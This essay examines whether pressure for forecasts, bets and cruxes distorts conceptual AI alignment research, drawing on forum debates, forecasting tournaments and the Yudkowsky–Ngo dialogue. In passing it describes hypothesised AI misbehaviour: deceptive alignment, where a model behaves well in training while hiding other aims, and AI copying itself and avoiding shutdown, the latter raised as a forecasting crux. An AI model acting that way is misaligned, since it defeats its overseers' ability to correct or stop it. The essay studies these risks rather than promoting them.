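# How pressure for testable predictions can distort conceptual alignment research

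## What is conceptual alignment research, and who asks it for predictions?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. For systems already on sale, researchers can check their work by running the system and observing what it does. But much of the worry behind the field concerns systems that do not exist yet, which would be more capable than any human and might work against their makers and prove impossible to correct. Claims about these systems are hard to test because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains, nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and then watch whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty, and argue from those to what they care about.

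Some alignment research consists almost entirely of argument. Its critics, several of whom do alignment research themselves, want researchers to make their claims checkable by giving a dated prediction, a bet, or a plain statement of what would change their minds. Others worry that researchers who must produce predictions will do so to the detriment of their ideas, even though the request sounds like ordinary good scientific practice.

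### Two definitions

*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (Shimi, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes dividing the field in two. Conceptual research consists of "deconfusion", which means clarifying a muddled idea such as deception or power-seeking by machines, and finding ways to deal with the problems this uncovers. Applied research runs experiments on those ideas and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. Shimi thought the field needed both, because conceptual work alone would produce abstract understanding that no one could put to use in time, and people doing only applied work would be skilled builders who did not know what to be careful of.

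The line between conceptual and applied research proved hard to draw. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably be fatal, asked in the comments where MIRI's own work belonged. Some of it consisted of software experiments aimed at new foundations for AI, far from mainstream machine learning. Shimi answered that he was classifying individual pieces of research rather than researchers, so MIRI's experiments counted as applied and the rest of its work as conceptual. Bensinger considered a grid instead, with one axis for how novel the imagined AI is and another for whether the work is done on whiteboards or in code. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wondered whether "conceptual" simply meant talking openly about superintelligence.

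Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defines conceptual research by how other people can check it. For some research, they can check whether a number goes up, as when engineers try to make a model score higher on a test. In what he calls normal science, reviewers ask whether the hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions follow from it and whether the mathematics is right. Conceptual research is the remaining work, where neither experiment nor proof helps much. People think about it, argue and come to a view, but they don't find out afterwards whether they were right. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

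Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense doesn't depend on how difficult or original the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could check it by experiment and by mathematics. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats philosophy as a narrower domain than conceptual research.

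Futurism fits awkwardly on Carlsmith's list, and it is the item that matters most here. Questions about the future have factual answers, but those answers aren't available when somebody has to decide whether to believe a forecast. A claim can therefore stop being conceptual once evidence becomes available. Carlsmith says this has already happened to some older discussions of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while hiding other aims, because researchers now have models capable enough to run tests on. Conceptual alignment research, in this sense, is AI safety work whose claims can't yet be settled by experiment or proof, so people judge it mainly by argument.

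Some conceptual alignment research looks quite mathematical. Carlsmith's examples include an attempt by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already makes true or false but that nobody has worked out. A referee can check the proofs in such a paper line by line, but no proof can establish whether the formal object captures the thing people were confused about. Shimi made much the same point to Bensinger when he called the mathematical model a tool for clarifying the underlying intuition.

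People disagree about how much conceptual alignment research matters. Carlsmith has met some who think it is basically the only alignment research worth doing and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence requires a good deal of it, though he is cautiously optimistic that humans could build an AI as good as the best alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. He also thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work. In his view, thinking and arguing give some signal, but disagreements last far longer in philosophy or politics than in the empirical sciences, and even physicists struggle to settle debates that yield no testable predictions. This weak record is the best reason to want some outside check on conceptual work, and people who value such work can share that reason.

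### What the claims look like

A capable AI may understand what people value and still not act on it, just as a con artist may understand his victim's wishes and still cheat him. MIRI's paper "The Value Learning Problem" states a version of this claim in its abstract: even a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". A participant quoted this version of the claim in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a long 2023 thread on LessWrong, the discussion site where much alignment writing first appears. The claim is hard to test on a machine, because someone who believes it can accept that a chatbot behaves well today without changing their mind about a much more powerful system.

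Another claim is that human values are too complicated to specify. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* collects statements of this claim by MIRI researchers. One of them, Nate Soares, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". People discussing the claim can now point to language models, and they disagree about what exactly the claim was.

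Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the thread that trouble will come without much warning. He said he expects AI "to look pretty great until it explodes", and thought that predicting visible failures beforehand is a bit like predicting visible failures at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, before it collapsed. If he is right, we should expect no alarming evidence in the years before a disaster, which is also what we should expect if no disaster is coming.

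### The complaint

The sharpest criticism of such claims comes from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout and is known for arguing that agents trained with reward will not, in general, come to want reward above all. In the thread, he wrote that he was frustrated by how rarely people bet or make quantitative predictions about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects. He added that words like "pre-paradigmatic" (said of a field that has no agreed methods yet) and "deconfusion", the word Shimi had used to describe the purpose of conceptual research, often shield alignment theorising from refutation. He did not think it was a coincidence that many of the standard alignment ideas "don't make any testable predictions until AI takeoff has begun". Takeoff is the stage at which AI progress becomes very fast, and on most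 pessimistic accounts, finding out then that an idea was wrong would be too late to help.

These are two separate complaints. The first is that people could make predictions and don't. The second is that the ideas might not yield early predictions, however willing their proponents are to make them. The first complaint can apply to someone whose theory is testable. Asking that person for predictions is the remedy, but it does nothing about the second complaint.

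One commenter strongly agreed with Turner's sentiment and recalled that in 2019 people presented the problem of a household robot that breaks things while it cleans as a serious part of alignment. If somebody built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned a room well without breaking vases, the commenter would consider a substantial part of the problem, as people described it in 2019, solved. But the commenter expected a large share of LessWrong users, perhaps most, to say they had never thought this was the hard part. Others in the thread remembered people saying in 2019 that it wasn't the hard part, and one of them provided a quotation. The commenter's prediction about how users would react was a guess, and nobody had counted how many held each view.

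Both complaints come from a thread that invited complaints, so they show that some well-informed people hold this view, but not how many do. On the other side, one participant, who described himself as a proponent of a risk model that makes no testable predictions before takeoff, admitted that this was an issue and that it made him defensive. But he thought there were legitimate reasons to expect no blatant evidence until it was too late, and he resented the demand for immediate, precisely worded bets. He compared it to a challenge that sets you up to lose if you accept and makes you look bad if you decline. Turner replied to Habryka that a theory is weaker if it allows anything to happen before the intelligence explosion, and that it should give way to any theory that predicts the present more precisely.

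### What the critics ask for

A *forecast* is a stated probability that an event will happen, where people will know by a given date whether it did. Turner offered something close to one when he put at least 50% on the first transformative AI systems being a natural outgrowth of today's language models with some extra software around them. His claim has no date, though, and two honest people could disagree about what counts as a natural outgrowth. To make it a forecast, somebody would have to add a date and write down in advance the criteria for what evidence would settle the question. *Resolution* is the decision, under those criteria, on whether the event happened. Writing the criteria tends to take the most work, and attempts to turn conceptual claims into forecasts often fail at this step because the claims depend on terms, such as "understands", "cares" and "deceptive", that people cannot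 agree how to observe. After resolution, a scoring rule can grade the forecaster's record.

A *bet* adds a stake and an opponent. Two people who disagree put up money or reputation on how an event will resolve, so they have to find an event on which they actually differ, which is harder than it sounds. Turner reported that he had recently tried and failed to work out a bet with "Nate", presumably Soares. He also recalled that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher more optimistic than MIRI, had tried to get MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky to bet during a series of written dialogues. Christiano did so partly out of irritation. Yudkowsky kept suggesting that reality takes people like Christiano by surprise, and Christiano thought this was nonsense and wanted him to bet on it. As Turner remembered it, they ended with a bet on how long AI would take to solve a challenge based on the International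 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which Turner found weak and beside the point. Another participant thought this summary was unfair to Yudkowsky, who had claimed to know the eventual outcome but not the path to it, just as people could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon without knowing when.

Another commenter praised LessWrong users who do trade on AI questions at Manifold, a prediction market site. The gap Turner complained of is between the many questions people will happily bet on and the few that would count as evidence against someone's whole view of the danger.

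A *crux* is a belief that, if it changed, would change its holder's mind on the larger question. Because it needs no probability or date, it is the easiest of these requests for a conceptual researcher to meet. The household robot is a proposed crux, since the commenter was asking whether such a machine would change anybody's mind and suspected that it would not. Habryka, apparently sincerely, offered a condition of his own when he agreed that humanity still being alive in 20 or 30 years should count against his model. But that condition can't help a reader judge this year whether he is right.

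### Where the request comes up

The demand for predictions comes up mostly in arguments, typically in forum threads like the one above. Outside the forums, the AI company Mechanize has published an essay that makes a similar charge against MIRI. Another contributor to the LessWrong thread, who had hidden all alignment posts from his homepage, wanted the site to adopt the hackers' rule that every claim must come with a working demonstration, but he doubted it would.

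Academic publishing puts a different pressure on researchers. Shimi observed that machine learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual alignment research, apart from some workshop papers that do little for a career. He quoted a comment in which Ryan Carey, while defending those venues, conceded that papers such as "Logical Inductors" and "AI safety via debate" are very hard to publish and that authors feel some pressure toward more conventional work. Carey thought this was an acceptable tradeoff for being part of a prestigious field. Shimi thought the difficulty of publishing explained why applied research had far outgrown conceptual research in people, papers and standing since 2014, when MIRI was more or less the whole field. Applied work is part of machine learning, usually involves experiments, and uses skills that universities teach.

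Neither of them describes a reviewer or a funder asking for a forecast. On their account, reviewers reward experiments. The pressure to offer forecasts, bets and cruxes comes through reputation instead. Nobody loses a grant in these stories, but someone who declines a bet in public may look evasive, and that hurts them on a forum where researchers find their colleagues and readers.

Together, the two pressures might distort the work in four ways. Researchers may make safe predictions, which are likely to come true whether or not the underlying theory is right. They may drift toward problems they can check soon, which is known as the streetlight effect. They may become locked in, reluctant to revise a position they have taken in public. And they may interpret outcomes in their own favour, deciding that a failed prediction nearly came true or that they never quite made it. Nobody appears to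 have measured any of these effects among alignment researchers, so most of the evidence comes from forecasters in other fields and from single cases.

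## What does a required forecast or crux gain?

People who ask for forecasts and cruxes expect them to make vague claims definite and to show two people where they disagree. They also expect a record of past forecasts to expose overconfident thinkers and to help readers who can't follow the arguments compare the people making them. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who study political forecasting and from one project on AI risk.

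### Vague claims

Much of the argument goes back to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring the predictions of political experts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. People who use the same phrase may not notice that they disagree. In *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

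Vague wording also protects people when events go against them. Two standard defences, according to Tetlock and colleagues, are that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Someone who gave no date or probability can use either one indefinitely.

A theorist who makes no forecast avoids having the theory tested by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one theory divided by its probability under a rival. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that next year's AI models will fail a certain honesty test, and a rival gives 20%. If the models fail, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A reader who thought the two theories equally likely should now put 80% on the first. A reader who thought the rival ten times as likely should now hold odds of 4 to 10 on the first, or about 29%. If the models pass, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, and the result counts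 just as strongly for the rival.

Suppose the first theorist says only that the models "might" fail. If that meant a probability of 0.9, a failure would favour the theory by 4.5 to 1, but if it meant 0.1, the same failure would favour the rival by 2 to 1. The theorist can choose the meaning after seeing the result, so readers learn nothing from the result.

Measuring how much a prediction supports a theory takes a probability from each side, because the support depends on the ratio between them. Turner's claim about today's language models came with a probability, but even with a date and resolution criteria, we couldn't say how much being right would count in his favour without knowing what probability his opponents would give. If a theorist can't say what a rival would expect, no outcome can favour either side. Nor can the event favour either side if both give it the same probability, since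 the ratio is then 1 however impressive the correct prediction looks. This is one reason why people who want a good record may choose easy questions.

Working out the probability of an observation under a rival view is useful even if nobody ever resolves the question. For example, someone who thinks a capable AI may understand what people value and still not act on it expects future models to answer questions about human values well. An optimist who thinks the models will also behave well expects the same, so good answers wouldn't favor either view. Anyone who tries to write down both probabilities will notice this and can look instead for an observation about how models act. I expect many arguments about alignment would go better if people did this at the start.

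### Keeping score

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it rains and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

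A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, but a series of scores can reveal overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten events and six of them happen. Six scores of 0.01 and four of 0.81 average 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Saying 60% every time would have averaged 0.24. Without written scores, people would probably remember mainly the six hits. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, says that people usually forget bad forecasts and that a pundit can live off one spectacular success for years.

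Tetlock's 2005 study is the best-known attempt to score expert predictions. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those who disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on longer-range forecasts in their own field, and to resist admitting mistakes. Because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part, his study could show that certain kinds of expert do worse, but the public couldn't use it to identify which individuals to stop listening to.

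From 2011 to 2013, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored a forecasting tournament. Five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions about subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. That method beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

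The team also randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions within the tournament. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and letting them work in teams or prediction markets added roughly another 10%. Each year the team put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite groups, and they continued to do well instead of falling back towards the average. Overconfidence was also low, at about the level of weather forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because tournaments penalize bad forecasters.

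This is good evidence that scoring can identify better forecasters and that people can learn to forecast better, but it only covers large sets of questions that resolve within a year or two. A conceptual alignment researcher might struggle to write even ten such questions that bear on their theory, let alone 200, and luck can strongly affect a score based on ten.

In 2014, Tetlock and colleagues also hoped that tournaments would make people argue better. They suspected that participants in polarised debates would learn to make more cautious claims once they risked being wrong in public. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes later examined the idea in a two-year tournament on US domestic events. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), describes tournaments as a way to get clashing factions to turn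 their beliefs into "nuanced probability judgments" and track their accuracy. According to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and forecasting training, people who actively forecast had less polarised policy preferences than people who didn't, described their own politics as more moderate, and saw the other side as more moderate too.

The result fits the theory, but people who keep forecasting for two years may differ from people who don't, and that could explain some of the gap. I'm also not sure how much a similar result would reassure an alignment researcher. More moderate politics may be good for a country, but a researcher whose extreme view about AI is right would become less accurate by moderating it.

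### Looking for the crux

People ask for cruxes mainly to find out what an argument is about. The best-known method, double crux, comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. The name refers to the method's aim, which is to find one belief that is a crux for both people.

In CFAR's example, one person thinks middle school pupils should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. The procedure goes like this:

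1. They find a disagreement. It can be a plain yes against a no, or a gap in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and picking specific test cases. CFAR suggests arguing about whether you should have said hello to Steve yesterday, instead of whether you should be more outgoing.
3. Each of them looks for their own cruxes, and then they compare lists. The supporter of uniforms might believe that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. If the opponent thinks this is false, and each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about it, they have a double crux.
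4. They imagine the answer coming out each way and check whether they would really change their minds.
5. They repeat the process, often because the first crux rests on another one that is easier to check.

CFAR counts finding the crux as progress even before anyone has settled it. Both people now accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms hide class differences and shouldn't if they don't, and somebody can study whether they do. But in his handbook version, Sabien calls the technique preliminary and notes that it "has yet to receive formal study".

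Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objects that most serious disagreements don't depend on a single shared crux. On a hard question, a thoughtful person's confidence usually comes from many considerations that point in different directions. An atheist who was no longer convinced by the argument that a good God wouldn't allow so much evil would probably remain fairly sceptical on other grounds, and a believer who accepted the argument might well keep believing. Lewis thinks single cruxes are rare in such cases and shared ones much rarer.

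Lewis also points out that a crux can work for only one side. He had a bet with Carl Shulman, who thought better of MIRI's research than Lewis did. Lewis expected that losing would turn his own view of MIRI from unfavourable to favourable, but he saw no reason why Shulman should have to make the opposite move if he lost. More broadly, Lewis thinks the useful part of double crux is the attitude it requires, such as wanting to learn from the other person, and that people who already have this attitude gain nothing more from the procedure. He prefers what he has seen good philosophers do: they discuss in order the considerations that weigh most with each of them, without expecting any one to settle the matter.

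CFAR partly acknowledges that a belief can rest on many reasons. It advises people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and carry on as best they can. Such a person could give up any three of the eight and still believe the conclusion. If asked which single belief would change their mind, they would have to answer that none would, which looks like dogmatism to anyone who hears only that answer. If they feel they must name one anyway, they may name a reason that doesn't really matter to them. This seems to me a serious problem for conceptual alignment research, where people often believe AI is dangerous because several arguments support that conclusion.

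### Testing the idea on AI risk

Finding the crux matters to outsiders even if nobody changes their mind. The post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* makes this case from the point of view of a reader who couldn't tell exactly where people disagreed about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together on a question that divides them.

The closest thing to a test is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that includes Tetlock, ran in April and May 2023 and described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven, whom FRI called "concerned", were all domain experts. FRI found them through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid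 for the project. For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments don't explain all of the fall.

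FRI also asked both groups to propose cruxes, usually events that would either happen or not by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls a question a convergent crux if learning its answer would, on average, bring two people's views closer together. A question that would move their views further apart is a divergent crux. The average weights both possible answers by how likely each one is.

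The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had developed capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would make the concerned group less worried. In the report's median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the two estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer in 2030 should shrink that gap, on average, to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, did worse.

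Rosenberg and colleagues use two imaginary people to illustrate how informative the participants' better questions were. A concerned person, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. They would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% also finds an event with a 20% chance, and would rise to 3.37% if it happened and drop to 0.41% if it didn't. The sceptic's event has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, meaning they think it is that many times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is decent evidence, but it would still leave the sceptic far below the concerned person's initial 25%.

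The results support Lewis in one respect, because the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants ranked questions about alignment research highest, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. FRI concluded that settling one group's uncertainties would often not persuade the other.

Nobody moved much, but FRI makes the sensible point that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the disagreement would probably be smaller already. The project still succeeded in finding where the two sides disagreed. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans on most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics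 and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust for forecasting. I think this last finding is the most useful for conceptual alignment research, because a researcher who wants to persuade the sceptics now knows that another careful argument is unlikely to do it.

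Some of this could have been learned without forecasts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the AI guests of Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the two sides' arguments into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises to find where they disagree. But this method covers only arguments people have already made, so it can't be used to measure how much someone would change their mind if a particular fact turned out to be true, which was the point of FRI's questions.

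Scientists who have worked with their opponents on ordinary experiments report somewhat more change in their beliefs, though they were asked a vaguer question. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the answers described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% amounted to saying that it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but some said they had learned when their own findings held and when their opponent's did.

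### When the numbers come due

Stated forecasts can inform outsiders even when they don't settle a disagreement. From June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters in an earlier FRI tournament discussed threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said he thought the numbers were still worth writing down. People at congressional hearings and policy workshops, he explained, assume the risk is big enough to discuss but hardly ever say what probability they start from. He wanted the public to be able to see what experts and accurate forecasters think, even if both groups turn out to be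 wrong.

Both groups of forecasters seem to have badly underestimated near-term AI progress, according to a September 2025 follow-up described in the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI test results that later occurred. That forecast earns a Brier score of about 0.82, which is terrible, and the public could learn this only because the superforecasters had committed to a number.

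It doesn't follow that the specialists were right about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues say the two groups in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about the long run. Where both groups gave similar probabilities to a near-term event, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, so the outcome is little evidence about which group to believe on extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* states that short-run questions help only if the events are precursors of the long-run danger. A mistake both groups made can therefore show that neither group's sense of the pace of AI progress deserved trust, without helping to settle their disagreement about extinction.

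### The missing record

Sometimes the complaint is that there is nothing to score. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, accused Yudkowsky of implying that he forecast AI better than other people without having the record to show it. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores predictions, for slowly updating in "excruciatingly predictable" directions. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes the credit whenever markets fall. To earn a forecaster's prestige, on this account, a person has to:

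- register the forecasts beforehand,
- word them so clearly that people agree on whether the event happened,
- attach probabilities, and
- make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

Jotto999 gave Yudkowsky credit for betting with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Christiano, but thought a few bets fell well short of this.

Yudkowsky had said he held back because he feared that putting his intuitions into explicit probabilities would make them "stupider", and because he considered naming particular years harmful to thinking. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as Tetlock had found, and asked how Yudkowsky would know whether his intuitions were any good if he never tested them. I think that's a fair question for someone who compares himself favourably with people who do get scored. It has less force against a researcher who makes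 no such comparison and only asks readers to consider an argument.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on AI forecasting, thought the post exaggerated. He argued that Yudkowsky could believe he understood AI better than most Metaculus users without claiming a better forecasting record, and said he believed the same of himself. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. Kokotajlo still agreed that track records and betting matter, and that outsiders who don't know the literature could reasonably defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

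Without scored forecasts, people in the comments argued over whose past views had held up better. Yudkowsky had said that events had favored him over Robin Hanson, an economist who debated him years earlier on whether AI would take off suddenly. Zack Davis supported him by quoting Hanson's expectation that AIs able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, would arrive well before AIs able to use random human writing. Language models seem to have refuted that. But Christiano thought the debate as a whole was much less clear. He agreed that Yudkowsky had been right about some things, including how general the methods would be, but thought the idea of a small group taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had at the time, since AI projects now cost billions. Davis said that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to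 count as a track record.

A month later, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* tried to piece together an informal record of Yudkowsky's forecasts from old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and judged it unfavorably. It conceded that how the examples were found matters for judging how representative they are. If Yudkowsky had registered his forecasts, nobody would have needed to choose examples.

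But scored forecasts can also mislead readers about how hard a problem is. David Johnston, who had forecast a Metaculus question about general AI, explained in the comments why his date had been so late. The question required a single system to handle both language tasks and game playing, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one, so his date reflected his view of researchers' interests more than his view of what AI could do. When DeepMind announced Gato, a system that combined such tasks, he moved his estimate from 2034 to 2026.

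The thread also contains a small example of what a forecast could have added. Habryka guessed that teams of about ten people would keep advancing the cutting edge of AI. Christiano thought projects were already outgrowing that size, and said the exchange was unproductive and only reinforced the post's point that people should predict something. Habryka agreed to look for a version they could test. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had become less confident in his view over the past year or so, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders. Neither man had said beforehand how large a team would count against Habryka's view or how likely he thought such a team was, so readers can't tell how much the 290 names should have changed Habryka's mind.

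## When does the lack of a near-term prediction count against a claim?

Asking theorists for predictions can distort good work only if some good work makes no near-term predictions. If every sound claim about future AI had consequences that people could check next year, a theorist who couldn't name any would have a bad theory, and asking for predictions would help expose it. So it matters whether a claim can be true, and reasonable to believe, while implying the same forecasts as rival claims for the next few years.

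Most of the debate over this question has used MIRI's views as the example. The fullest argument is a typed conversation from late 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who shares some of Yudkowsky's worry but not his confidence. They discussed why Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to be so dangerous.

### What Ngo asked for

Part of Yudkowsky's case rests on expected utility theory, an account of how a consistent agent makes choices. The agent gives each possible outcome of an action a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. If it values money in proportion to the amount, it will prefer a 50% chance of $100 (worth 50) to an 80% chance of $50 (worth 40). Yudkowsky argued that if an agent's choices don't fit this pattern, someone could drain its money by offering it trades it would accept. He expects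 any AI that can carry out difficult plans to roughly follow expected utility theory, and to steer the world towards whatever goals it ended up with.

Ngo had a reason to be wary. Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had admitted a mistake from his old debate with Hanson. He had focused on AI that improves its own design, and had missed that researchers would get powerful systems first by simply using far more computing power. Yudkowsky thought his old argument was still right about its own subject, but Ngo concluded that an idea can be right in the abstract and still matter less than its author expects. He suspected this was also true of Yudkowsky's claims about planning.

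So Ngo asked whether successes in economics were good evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence, because evolution had shaped our ancestors to run around the savanna and their descendants went to the Moon. Ngo said he meant successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that there weren't many, because people had usually already covered the same ground with shallower predictions. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that humans will enjoy sex. He thought this should count as a success even though everyone already knew it, because if that theory were false, creatures might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

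Ngo agreed that most of a good theory's predictions won't be new. But people had derived some new ones from the theory of evolution, and he thought a theory as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed should provide some too. Yudkowsky predicted that a large network, trained until it solves many novel problems, will by default come to weigh outcomes and likelihoods in roughly the way the theory describes. Nobody could check that yet, so Ngo asked again for a prediction that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky then predicted that people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer actions that will probably get them things they strongly want. He said his forecast of catastrophe rested on nothing more exotic than this. He also said the theory made the same kind of claim about things we can't check yet as about things we can, and Ngo replied that any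 theory can do that.

Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange. Almost every account of human behaviour implies that people want some things more than others, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the observation can't favour expected utility theory over its rivals. It may still show that the theory isn't false, which is worth something, but many theories pass the same test.

Ngo worried mainly about self-deception. People who find a theory that fits the known facts well tend to overestimate how strongly those facts support it, and he thought falsifiable predictions were "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid this. Yudkowsky asked him what unique prediction he expected from a theory this simple, and how it could be proved if it were true. He also pointed out that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. He argued that anyone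 who forecasts advanced AI has to reason from facts about those two, and that people who decline to do so out of modesty rely on another, unstated theory. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made the problem worse, because nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about even these two.

He said that simple ideas such as probability had led to successful novel predictions, and gave the example of the central limit theorem (roughly, averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve). Yudkowsky said that in that case he could claim every optimisation algorithm built on expected utility, although he thought such a claim was too easy to make and beside the point. Ngo found these examples better than nothing but unsatisfying.

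Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed. Without one, he behaves like a person lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, with less confidence than if he had a map. This is a sensible policy, but it leaves open how much less confident to be. Earlier in the conversation, Ngo had asked him for the probability that something he would call a miracle would save us. Yudkowsky would say only that it was below 10%, and that much of this came from how unprepared we are to take advantage of one. That estimate is very confident for someone without an experimentally confirmed theory.

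### Does the idea mean anything?

Ngo explained his request more clearly in a later public discussion. Extracts from it open the transcript in the same series where Shah and Yudkowsky continue the argument. Yudkowsky suggested there that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the physical world, which astronomers could test by looking for Neptune. Probability theory is more like a tool for reasoning, and nobody expects it to make that kind of discovery. He thought that with a tool, we should ask how we know it fits the case at hand.

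Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the idea made sense at all. When Yudkowsky called some fact a prediction of his theory, Ngo felt as if the investor George Soros had called it a prediction of reflexivity, Soros's theory of how investors' beliefs change the markets they are about. Ngo didn't think such a theory was definite enough to make predictions. The best remedy would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole idea, but that had proved difficult, so Ngo asked for impressive predictions as a backup. He compared this to asking someone to bet, which helps separate real predictions from explanations made up afterwards.

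This is a better argument for predictions than the claim that science requires them. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but argued that outside observers who don't have time to absorb and evaluate them need other evidence that those intuitions track reality.

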